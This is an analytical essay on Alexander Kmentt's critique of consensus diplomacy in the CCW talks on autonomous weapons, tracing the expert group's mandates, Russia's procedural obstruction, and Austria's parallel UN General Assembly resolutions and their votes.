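# Alexander Kmentt's critique of consensus diplomacy in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

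## The weapons convention, its expert group and the consensus rule

Alexander Kmentt is an Austrian diplomat who criticises how states conduct their talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where a single government can block a decision. He directed the disarmament department of the Austrian foreign ministry from 2011 to 2016 and again from 2021, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2025), and became Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva in December 2025. He is one of the architects of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Alexander Kmentt* credits him with organising a conference in Vienna in December 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons and with developing a pledge that 135 states later supported. He presided over the first meeting of the treaty's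 parties in June 2022. The treaty's supporters had given up on a consensus-bound forum and gone to the UN General Assembly, so Kmentt has already helped to get round a similar deadlock once.

*Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kmentt, 2025) gives a working definition of an autonomous weapons system as a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition. The operator of a remotely piloted drone chooses each target on a screen, whereas the user of an autonomous system makes an earlier and less specific decision to activate it in some place and for some time, and the software then chooses the targets. This is in tension with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected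 harm to civilians against the military gain, and take precautions, and the states that wrote those duties had human judgement in mind.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The main convention contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions and restrictions are in separate protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States added the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons, and the one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only those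 that consent. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons inside the CCW are therefore asking for a sixth protocol.

### From a UN report to a mandate

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought autonomous weapons before governments in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. The CCW's parties held informal meetings of experts on the subject in each of the next three years. As they prepared for the Fifth Review Conference (the parties hold one about every five years, and it can open negotiations), several states proposed a formal group. The United States thought this premature, and Russia urged caution because no standard definition existed, according to *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, a report by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament advocacy programme that monitors these meetings. Neither government blocked the proposal.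 In December 2016, the conference set up an "open-ended" Group of Governmental Experts, meaning that any party may take part, and gave it ten days of meetings for 2017, as the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records. The group can go on meeting only for as long as the parties keep renewing its mandate, which sets what it may do and by when.

By 2019 the expert group had adopted 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies in full to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles reaffirm existing law and guide the group's work, but they do not prohibit anything.

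The mandates that followed expanded in small steps. For 2022 the parties asked the group to "consider proposals" and elaborate possible measures, and for 2023 they asked it to "intensify" that consideration. In November 2023 they went further and asked it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its ...". This wording, recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), still framed the talks three years later. It leaves open whether the result would be a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates obligations for the states that join it, or only a political declaration. Because the mandate asked only for "elements", the group was to draft the possible contents of an agreement, and the parties would have to decide later whether to negotiate one. They gave the group ten days of meetings a year, asked it to finish "preferably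 before the end of 2025", and required it to report by the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

Much of the drafting since then has followed what diplomats call the two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law. The second would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long they may operate, so that the people using them keep enough control to obey the law. The idea predates the 2023 mandate. At the expert group's July 2022 meeting, eight states proposed a protocol with prohibitions and regulations, and seven European states submitted a paper with the same structure, as Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recounts.

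Support for the structure is broad, but states that agree to prohibit what is already unlawful can still disagree about which weapons those are. That depends on how predictable a system has to be, how well its operator has to understand it, and how much human control is enough. Kmentt reports that states still differ on all of these, and that a small group would prefer to draw no lines at all.

The group's working document is the rolling text, a draft of possible elements that its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced in August 2024 and has revised repeatedly since. It covers how to characterise an autonomous weapon, which prohibitions and regulations should apply, and how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Delegations propose wording, and the chair issues a new version that tries to bring their positions closer. *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains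 status quo* (2024), by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that has pressed for a treaty, points out that states have no duty to adopt the final version, however many of them helped to write it.

### Where the consensus rule comes from

Article 8 of the CCW, reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), sets the rules for adding protocols. Any party may propose one, and if a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference to consider it. The conference may agree on protocols, "which shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". These rules do not use the word "consensus", but the states that negotiated the convention adopted it by consensus on 10 October 1980, according to a historical note by the legal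 scholars Schindler and Toman on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Under the usual reading of "same manner", a majority therefore cannot adopt a new protocol over an objection.

The rules of procedure add little. In the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the chapter on decision-making is a single sentence, which says that the conference takes its decisions in accordance with Article 8. That article contains the same phrase about protocols but nothing on how to settle an agenda or approve a report, so consensus on such everyday business is mostly a habit. The expert group is the exception, because its mandate requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". Changing the rules is not easy either, because under the 2006 draft an amendment takes a decision of the conference, and a state that is content with consensus can object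 to that decision too.

A 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted by Human Rights Watch, defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". Typically, the chair puts a text to the room, asks whether anyone objects, and declares it adopted if nobody does. Delegations that dislike the text can still express their regret afterwards. Silence counts as agreement, and the parties elected the chair of their 2023 meeting through a written procedure in which no reply meant yes. A single state can block a decision, and its objection needs no legal basis. The objection can also be conditional, with the state offering to let the decision through in exchange for a concession.

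Because protocols are optional, a state doesn't need a veto to avoid being bound by one; it can decline to join. The veto gives it the further power to stop other states from adopting the rule among themselves within the CCW.

States can also veto procedural decisions. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the expert group's agenda, saying that sanctions imposed after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The group lost two of its five days and spent the other three in closed informal sessions. In July states disagreed over the group's report because Russia wanted it to record that nobody had objected to the informal sessions in March. Germany proposed that the group meet for 20 days in 2023, and most states agreed, but Russia and a few others did not.

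The consensus rule's effect is hardest to see from outside in the group's reports, because a text does get adopted. In May 2023 the chair at the time, Flávio Damico of Brazil, circulated a draft report with a description of autonomous weapons and prohibitions centred on human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) describes the version the group finally adopted as "hollow", with every state accepting a position offered by the most reluctant. That is a campaigner's judgement, but the rule does create this pressure, since a drafter who needs every delegation not to object will cut whatever the last objector dislikes.

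### Two blocked meetings

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was an opportunity to open negotiations. The expert group had met several times that year to prepare for it, but earlier that month had failed to reach consensus on any recommendations. At the conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 states, spoke of an "urgent need" for a legally binding instrument, and Austria, New Zealand, South Africa and the Holy See called for negotiations. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol. The parties agreed to ten more days of expert talks in 2022, under the "consider proposals" mandate.

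The states opposed to a protocol did not all want the same thing. Klare (2022) reports in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that Russia and the United States both favoured a non-binding code of conduct, whereas Human Rights Watch says Russia opposed new rules of any kind. Russia's later statements fit the second account better. In November 2024 its delegation told the other parties that existing law already covers these weapons and does not need adapting. The difference hardly mattered under the consensus rule, since either position was enough to stop a protocol.

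The majority accepted so little, even though each of its members also had a veto, because it had more to lose if the talks lapsed. An objection from Austria or South Africa would have left the expert group with no mandate for 2022. States that wanted a treaty would have lost their only forum, while those that wanted no new rules would have lost nothing. Switzerland and 15 others let the decision pass, then put their dismay on record and asked governments to invoke consensus "responsibly and seldom". Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to look for another route.

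The three-day annual meeting of November 2024 stalled before the parties reached any substantive question. One of their first tasks was to confirm the rules of procedure that an earlier conference had adopted in 2016. Russia attached a condition, described by Varella (2024) in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Non-governmental organisations could attend the official plenary sessions and submit papers, but each could speak only once, informally, after states had finished every agenda item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Russia argued that the existing chapter on observers was too vague.

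At least eleven delegations rejected this, among them Austria, Germany, Japan, Peru and the United States. Austria replied that a state which finds a statement too political can already raise a point of order. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the authority to reinterpret the rules so heavily when its task was only to confirm them. Several hours of closed consultations did not resolve the disagreement, and the chair proposed continuing in "informal mode", with interpreters and the other usual services but no public webcast. No delegation objected, so the proposal passed by consensus. Observers kept their seats. On the last day the parties argued over how their report should describe the change. Russia wanted it to say that the parties had *decided* to meet informally, while most others called it a practical arrangement by the chair. They agreed on a paragraph stating that "no consensus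 on this matter was reached" and that the arrangement set no precedent.

The procedural obstruction did limited damage. The parties lost most of one day out of three, and the public could no longer follow the debate. But the parties still set the expert group's dates for 2025, and the group continued its work on the rolling text. They had also failed to confirm the rules the year before, yet at that meeting they agreed the group's most ambitious mandate so far, on elements of an instrument. The 2021 conference is stronger evidence against consensus, because a few objections there decided the outcome.

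### How the General Assembly decides

All 193 UN member states can vote in the General Assembly, whether or not they have joined the CCW, and a resolution passes by majority. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. A state that objects can vote against a resolution and explain why, but it cannot stop the others from adopting it. Austria has sponsored resolutions on autonomous weapons in the Assembly since 2023.

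The Assembly's resolutions are easier to adopt, but they do not bind states. The Assembly can call for rules, request reports and convene consultations, but none of this obliges a government to change what its army buys. It can also launch negotiations on a treaty, which binds the states that join. It did so for the nuclear ban treaty, with Austria playing a leading part in 2016.

The General Assembly also started the process that led to the CCW. According to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980), an Assembly resolution of December 1977 called the conference, which 85 states attended in Geneva over the next three years. The convention's preamble also mentions the possibility that the Assembly will examine whether to broaden the convention's prohibitions. Yet the states at that conference adopted their text by consensus, while those that negotiated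 the nuclear ban treaty decided by vote. Starting in the Assembly therefore does not by itself remove the veto, which depends on the rules the negotiating states adopt for their conference.

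## Kmentt's case against relying on consensus, and for work in the General Assembly

Kmentt set out his criticism most fully in the January/February 2025 issue of *Arms Control Today*, the magazine of the Arms Control Association in Washington. He still headed the Austrian foreign ministry's disarmament department, but he wrote in his own name, with a note that his views were not necessarily Austria's. This let him criticize other governments more bluntly than he could have in an official statement.

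Kmentt's argument begins in 2016, when the CCW's parties set up the expert group. He says they chose the CCW partly because it looked like the place to deal quickly with urgent questions of humanitarian law. But he adds that "a few states" also promoted it because they knew its working method could be exploited to block progress. He does not name these states or offer evidence, so the claim rests on his standing as head of Austria's disarmament department until that year. It fits the record only loosely, since the United States and Russia were both lukewarm about having a formal group at all, which is odd if they were steering the subject into a forum they could control. Still, a government that wants no group can prefer one in Geneva to one in New York.

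Kmentt also objects to the consensus rule itself, which lets one state block a decision. He singles out Russia, which he says has used procedure to delay discussions and has kept expressions of urgency out of the group's reports. The disputes over the agenda in March 2022 and over observers at the November 2024 annual meeting support his claim about delay. So does a later dispute over observers' rights, which Russia used to hold up the Review Conference in November 2026, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. He doesn't blame only Russia, though. Other states developing these weapons have shown little interest in negotiating a treaty, and the consensus rule lets them stay silent as long as another state objects.

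Kmentt calls the result a "Groundhog Day dynamic", in which delegations hold serious discussions every year without limiting any weapons. He grants that the talks have improved everyone's understanding of the problem and that the rolling text of November 2024 showed progress on substance, but he objects that the group never moves from discussion to negotiation.

The delay matters to Kmentt's argument because he expects the weapons to become cheaper and spread across conflicts worldwide, after which governments will find it much harder to reverse course. He mentions early examples in Ukraine and Gaza but gives no figures, so this is a forecast. If he is right, a state that wants no new rules benefits about as much from talks that go on indefinitely as from talks that collapse.

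### Procedure as an excuse

Kmentt blames the consensus rule but then writes that "the procedural barriers are, in the end, excuses for political choices". This seems to undercut his criticism of the rule. Moving to a forum that votes would help if the rule were the real obstacle, but governments that use it only as an excuse could find another excuse there.

The two claims fit together better if Kmentt means the choices of the states that opposed a protocol in 2021. Those states did not want a protocol and would have opposed one under any procedure. Some states refuse for political reasons, and the consensus rule lets their refusal stop the rest.

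The remark also applies to governments that say they want a treaty. The CCW does not prevent them from negotiating one elsewhere, as supporters of the nuclear ban did. Kmentt complains that insisting on universal agreement lets states look committed to multilateralism while they blame others for the lack of results. On this view, the veto is convenient for them too, because it spares them from deciding whether they would accept a treaty without the major military powers. This makes the remedy harder, since changing the forum will not make a hesitant government willing to proceed without the United States or Russia.

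It may also explain why his proposals for Geneva are conventional. He does not ask the parties to change the CCW's rules or close the expert group. He wanted the group to recommend negotiations on a binding two-tier instrument by the end of 2025, a year before its final deadline. That recommendation would have needed consensus, and Kmentt was counting on political pressure to make the last objectors give way. The group did not make the recommendation by that date.

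### What the Geneva talks leave out

Some of Kmentt's complaints would apply even if the CCW made decisions by vote. One is that the expert group's work is confined to international humanitarian law. Police forces and border guards could use the same technology outside armed conflict, where human rights law sets much tighter limits on killing. For example, a police officer may not shoot a suspect who poses no immediate danger, although a soldier may lawfully attack an enemy combatant who poses none. A protocol could therefore satisfy humanitarian law and still leave these uses without adequate rules.

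Kmentt also thinks the group neglects the ethics of machines that target people. He argues that being targeted by a machine strips victims of their dignity, and that a system which sorts people into groups may reproduce the biases in its training data. He thinks the November 2024 rolling text did not deal effectively with weapons aimed at people. He sees the same neglect of risks to international security. Governments may use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe, and two automated forces may escalate a clash faster than anyone can stop it. Many states have asked for a wider discussion, he reports, but "certain actors" opposed it, so the veto is also part of the reason the group's remit is narrow.

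Another problem is that many countries of the Global South do not take part in the talks, although Kmentt expects cheap autonomous weapons to reach them eventually. The public also pays little attention to the talks, so there is "little critical focus on those blocking progress". This matters a good deal to his strategy, because pressure can move the objectors only if people notice that they are objecting.

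### Why he wants both forums

Kmentt has consistently argued that work in the General Assembly should supplement the Geneva talks. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, quotes him as saying that the expert group "must certainly progress to negotiations" on a binding instrument as soon as possible, and that "in addition to this" supporters need to build momentum elsewhere, including in the Assembly. He wanted to move the subject "much higher on the political agenda".

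He gave a fuller account in April 2026, in a speech to the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue between Southeast Asian states and outside powers. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) told the delegates that a single forum was not enough. He said the Assembly's resolutions "democratize" the debate because every UN member can take part, including states that have not joined the CCW or lack the capacity to follow its meetings. CCW membership, he noted, was low in the delegates' own region. The Assembly can also take up subjects that the Geneva talks neglect, and the risk of escalation is clearly within the First Committee's remit. UN members can use the resolutions to tell the expert group what they expect of it.

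"Democratize" is somewhat too strong a word for what the Assembly can do. More than sixty UN members are outside the CCW, and in New York they can vote, but only on non-binding resolutions. They can already attend the Geneva meetings as observers, and Kmentt invited his listeners to attend the Review Conference that way. The practical gain is mostly that meetings in New York are easier to attend, since nearly every government has a mission there.

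The Geneva talks have already produced a draft, known as the rolling text. Kmentt described it as translating the principles of humanitarian law, which were written for humans, to the conditions of autonomous warfare, and he hoped it would become the basis for negotiations. The draft took years of work, with the military powers taking part. A rival process would have to reuse that work or start without it, and would give reluctant states a reason to stop cooperating on the draft.

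### A warmer tone in 2026

By the time of that speech, Kmentt sounded much more hopeful and said the expert group was "close to the finishing line". In 2025 he had called reliance on universal consensus "disingenuous" and described giving power to only the most militarized states as a "political failure". In 2026 he mentioned neither Russia nor the consensus rule, and spoke of "a few remaining countries" whose concerns he said the others should address.

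His new position partly explains this. He had become Austria's ambassador in Geneva four months earlier and now spoke for his government. The ASEAN Regional Forum includes Russia and the United States, either of which could block a decision in November. Publicly accusing them of bad faith would have been a poor way to seek their agreement.

The talks had also progressed by September 2025, when 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Kmentt's view of the draft had changed less than his tone, since he had already written in the 2025 article that many states were close to agreeing on the key rules. Even with a nearly finished text, states can still be far from deciding to negotiate a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more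 talks* (2026) reports that the Review Conference in November 2026 left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

### The first resolution and the Vienna conference

Austria's work in the Assembly began in 2022 with a joint statement in the First Committee, which 70 states supported. A year later Austria and a group of states from several regions introduced the first resolution on the subject. In it, the Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others in a report, and put the subject on its agenda for the following year, but did not call for negotiations.

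The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the states that voted against, after eleven votes on individual provisions. In the full Assembly that December, 152 states voted in favour, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In his article, Kmentt writes that 164 states backed the resolution, which is the committee figure.

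The UN Secretary-General's report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), came out in July and reproduces 45 submissions from governments, some of them joint. China, Israel and the United States sent submissions, as did Russia and India, which had voted against the resolution. This was a modest success for the Assembly route, because it got the reluctant states to put their positions in writing alongside everyone else's. Kmentt reads the report as evidence of widespread support for a binding instrument, but it also records dissent on the central idea, including the view that a focus on "meaningful human control" is not useful.

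While governments were preparing their submissions, Austria hosted the conference "Humanity at the Crossroads" in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people attended, including representatives of 144 states, more than are party to the CCW. Panels discussed subjects that the expert group had largely passed over. Austria then issued a chair's summary without negotiating it with the participants, and invited other states to associate themselves with it.

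The summary calls for a two-tier approach, but its first tier is wider than the one in Geneva because it would also prohibit weapons that are "ethically unacceptable". Going by Austria's own submission to the Secretary-General, this could mean banning systems that target people in a way that violates human dignity, whether or not the systems can comply with humanitarian law. Twenty states, including Austria, had associated themselves with the summary by the time the UN published it. By 2025 the number was 40, fewer than three in ten of the states that attended the conference. Interest in the subject was thus much wider than support for Austria's version of a treaty.

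### Two days in New York

The Assembly's second resolution mandated open informal consultations in New York in 2025, where states could discuss issues from the Secretary-General's report that the expert group had not covered in detail. The First Committee approved the resolution on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports. The full Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The forum post attributes the five extra votes in favour to states such as Botswana and Grenada that had not voted yes in committee.

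The consultations lasted only two days. Minor (2024) writes in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* that states opposed to discussions outside Geneva had made "a concerted push" to limit the consultations. Stop Killer Robots likewise blames a few highly militarised states for narrowing the text. Kmentt told Klare that he regretted both the two-day limit and the lack of a more explicit focus on regulation.

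This episode makes the contrast between the two forums less sharp. No state had a veto in New York, and with only three votes against, Austria and the other sponsors could have lost dozens of supporters and still won, but they weakened the text. They probably did so because an Assembly resolution is not binding, so much of its value lies in the size of the majority, and sponsors who want a large majority will bargain with doubters. They also took care to protect the Geneva talks by writing into the resolution that the consultations must support the expert group's mandate.

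Delegates from 96 states, about half the UN's membership, attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. Austria (2025) called the consultations a "bridge" between the Assembly and the CCW, and the expert group's chair briefed the meeting. Austria raised issues that the Geneva talks had left out. It asked delegates which human rights concerns would remain if the CCW agreed on a two-tier instrument. It also asked whether export controls could keep these weapons away from armed groups and criminals, or whether states would have to act while companies were still developing them. Other issues it raised were environmental damage and the trauma that the weapons might cause to soldiers, civilians and aid workers.

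These are useful questions, and they support Kmentt's claim that the Assembly can hold a broader discussion. But the meeting had a mandate only to further understanding, so it could not turn the answers into rules.

### The resolutions of 2025 and 2026

The third resolution deferred more to the Geneva talks. Austria (2025) introduced the draft on 24 October 2025 as encouragement for the expert group. In the adopted text, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". It also praised the group's "substantial progress", so Kmentt's optimism the following April matched the text Austria had already put to a vote. The Assembly did not mandate another round of consultations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges".

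Stop Killer Robots called this a "modest approach" and were disappointed that it contained no call to launch negotiations. Some of the wording had also softened. In 2024 the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a treaty, but in 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them. However, the phrase about future negotiations went a little beyond the expert group's mandate, which does not cover what should follow the elements. The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly voted 164 to 6 in favour on 1 December, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record.

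The Assembly had also kept the subject on its agenda for the next session, and in October 2026 a fourth resolution won 163 votes in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Support in the Assembly has therefore been very broad from the start but has hardly grown, so the votes show little of the momentum Kmentt may have hoped for. Between 91 and 93 per cent of the states voting in committee backed each of the first three resolutions, and the small changes in the totals are due in large part to which states were present.

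The lists of co-sponsors, which Stop Killer Robots publishes each year, suggest the opposite. Fifteen members of NATO, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, sponsored the 2023 draft in committee. In 2024 only Belgium, Croatia and Norway did, and in 2025 only Belgium. The creation of a separate meeting in New York could explain the first drop, but the sponsors did not come back in 2025, when the draft included no new meeting. Sponsoring a resolution is a stronger commitment than voting for it, and the governments that stopped are the kind Kmentt most needs to persuade, Western states that share his frustration with Geneva but are wary of any process that might leave out the major powers.

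## The case for keeping the talks in Geneva, and Kmentt's replies

Some governments that want the talks to stay in Geneva want no new law. Others want a treaty but think it would be worth little unless the military powers joined it.

Of the governments discussed here, Russia most plainly opposes new law. In its submission to the Secretary-General's 2024 report to the UN General Assembly, it saw "no convincing grounds" for new limits on these weapons and called even "rules of conduct" premature. Israel wrote that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that nothing in it requires human control over weapons. The United Kingdom also sees no gap in the law, but wants the expert group to write an authoritative statement of how the law applies.

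The United States' opposition to a binding instrument used to be more conditional. At the 2023 committee vote, its delegate said that the time was "not right" to negotiate one and that states first had to clarify how existing law applies, according to the official record, the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). The United States and six allies had proposed draft articles for that purpose. By March 2026, the United States and Russia were among the opponents of any new binding instrument, as Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. India wants the expert group to agree first on what an autonomous weapon is.

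Switzerland supports negotiating an instrument, but wrote in 2024 that "no other multilateral forum seems to be better placed" than the CCW. Italy co-sponsored the first Assembly resolution and still called the convention "by far the most suitable forum". Varella and Acheson (2023), who are critics of consensus, report in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* that Spain backed both a binding instrument and the CCW at the annual meeting of November 2023. China told the same meeting that it would support a treaty against fully autonomous lethal weapons once states shared a definition and conditions were "ripe", which could take a long time. European governments do not all agree, and Ireland welcomed parallel initiatives as a complement to the expert group.

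Some people may also prefer Geneva because they think rules develop in small steps, which gives them less reason to leave a slow forum. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that officials are weighing many options between a treaty and nothing. He writes that some value non-binding declarations or guidance as steps towards later law, while others fear that a modest result would close off anything stronger.

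### How the four governments voted

Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and Israel abstained both times. Some states that voted with Austria still wanted to keep the talks in Geneva. The United States voted in favour in the 2023 committee vote and in the Assembly's roll call of December 2024. But its delegate had said in 2023 that Washington welcomed the Secretary-General's report as a contribution to the expert group's work and did not support "a parallel process". South Korea also voted yes while insisting that the group remain the "central and unique forum".

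India moved the furthest, voting against the resolution in 2023, abstaining in 2024 and voting in favour in 2025. In *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2025), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN acknowledges the sponsors' efforts to accommodate India's concerns, but repeats that the CCW is the appropriate forum.

The vote totals for 2025 and 2026 do not show how the United States, Russia and Israel voted. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the United States and Russia opposed two other First Committee resolutions in 2025, one on military AI and one on AI in nuclear command systems. American support for Austria's resolutions may therefore not have lasted beyond 2024.

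### The chair's defence of the process

Robert in den Bosch, the expert group's chair, defends the process by pointing to the text it has produced. At a briefing in New York in October 2025, he described "genuine efforts" by states to bridge their differences. Delegations had come closer on several principles, including that humans cannot transfer their accountability to machines. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) also records that they still disagreed about how much to prohibit and whether the measures should be legal or political.

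Patient drafting has produced a compromise on the wording about human control. The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" and speaks of appropriate levels of human judgment. Russia considers the phrase political and without legal meaning. By March 2026 the rolling text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which gives each side a word it can use. Whether the compromise would restrain anyone depends on how states interpret "context appropriate".

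In den Bosch opposes delay, and told Le Poidevin that if states wait, "We will be overtaken by technological developments". He also acknowledged that consensus was hard to reach even on non-binding elements, and warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW could not agree. His defence of the Geneva talks doesn't really address Kmentt's complaint that the discussions never turn into negotiations.

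### Expertise

The United States and Israel defend the CCW by citing the expertise of its delegates. American officials wrote in 2024 that delegations to the expert group routinely include people with military, technical, legal and policy experience. Israel thinks such expertise helps the convention balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns, and credits it with "the greatest practical effect on the ground" of any work on conventional weapons.

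This matters because the subject is unusually hard to define. Sauer (2021) recounts in *Stepping back from the brink* that confusion over definitions plagued the first two or three years of the Geneva talks. Delegates were looking for a category of hardware, like the landmine, even though almost any weapon can have autonomous functions. They gradually began asking which steps of an attack, from finding a target to striking it, a machine performs without a person. Sauer favours binding regulation, so his account is not an excuse for inaction. Newcomers in New York could easily repeat the early confusion.

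Kmentt agrees that the talks have taught governments a great deal, but he gives much of the credit to civil society and academia, who can also speak in New York. Governments can send their military lawyers there too. The Geneva group's expertise is mostly in humanitarian law, but even Switzerland, a loyal supporter of the CCW, lists stability, proliferation, export control and ethics among the aspects that need a broader approach. Kmentt's argument is the stronger one. The remaining difficulty is political, since a government that disliked the New York talks could keep its experts at home.

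The CCW's defenders also describe it as inclusive. Russia wrote in 2024 that all interested parties were welcome in the expert group. But at the November 2023 annual meeting, Russia had raised much the same objection to observers that it would raise a year later, and the parties settled the group's new mandate behind closed doors. Observers had to leave the room while states discussed the draft report.

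### Duplicated work

India abstained in 2024 partly because it regards parallel mandates as "a duplication of efforts and resources", as its Permanent Mission to the UN put it in *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2024). Russia saw no "added value" in the New York consultations and predicted that they could undermine the search for agreement in Geneva. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) also objects that the draft resolution switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". Israel also insists on the word "lethal". The wording matters because two forums that use different terms could end up regulating different weapons.

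A second forum can also weaken bargaining in the first. A delegation that expects a better text in New York has less reason to make concessions in Geneva, and one that fears a worse text in New York may hold back in both forums. Small foreign ministries may struggle to staff two sets of talks.

South Africa shared this concern even though it supported a binding instrument. It voted for the 2023 resolution as a whole but abstained on the paragraph requesting a report from the Secretary-General. Its delegate argued that the CCW's parties had already made their views clear, that states should respect the integrity of the Geneva process, and that the report would be expensive.

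Kmentt replies that much of what he wants to discuss elsewhere is missing from the Geneva talks, so discussing it elsewhere would not duplicate them. India's position supports his argument. India says the expert group is covering "the full range of challenges and concerns", but it voted against a paragraph of the 2024 resolution because, it said, human rights law and criminal law do not belong in the First Committee. If Geneva keeps to humanitarian law and the First Committee leaves out human rights, neither will properly address police use of these weapons. The Human Rights Council could, but it would be another parallel forum.

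Russia's prediction has not come true so far. Four months after the New York consultations, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. But the consultations lasted only two days, which makes them a weak test. A treaty negotiation in the Assembly would compete directly with the Geneva talks over wording and for political attention, and Kmentt's reply about neglected subjects does not cover such a negotiation.

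India's change of vote suggests that sponsors can satisfy this objection by making concessions. India did not specify which concerns the sponsors had accommodated, but the 2025 resolution left out further consultations in New York. If those consultations were one of the concerns, Austria gained India's vote by asking the Assembly to do less.

### Consensus and security interests

Several states told the Secretary-General that negotiations on international security should proceed by consensus. India said that states "inhabit differing security realities" and should look for common ground that takes everyone's concerns into account. A country with a hostile neighbour and a long border may need a weapon that a safer country can easily give up, and it has reason to fear that a majority of safer countries will outvote it. Consensus forces the others to bargain with it. A government that helped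 to shape a rule, and could have stopped it, also has less excuse for breaking it later. Votes can leave lasting resentment. In 2023 Cuba was still complaining that states had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by "a premature vote".

Kmentt replies that the rules under discussion in Geneva already reflect more than ten years in which governments have vocally represented military interests. He calls it "disingenuous" to insist on universal consensus before regulating, because few international issues have it and requiring it "effectively guarantees standstill".

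This argument works well against Russia. A government that opposes every new rule is not using consensus to get a better one, and the claim that states keep the rules they agreed to is irrelevant if they never agree to any. In November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the CCW's parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

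Kmentt's word "disingenuous" is unfair to Switzerland or Italy, which can sincerely want rules and still judge that a treaty without the major powers would achieve too little. Elsewhere in the article he is milder about such governments, calling their caution understandable "on the surface" but "probably shortsighted". He also doesn't make the simpler reply that CCW protocols are optional, so a country that fears for its security can stay out without stopping everyone else.

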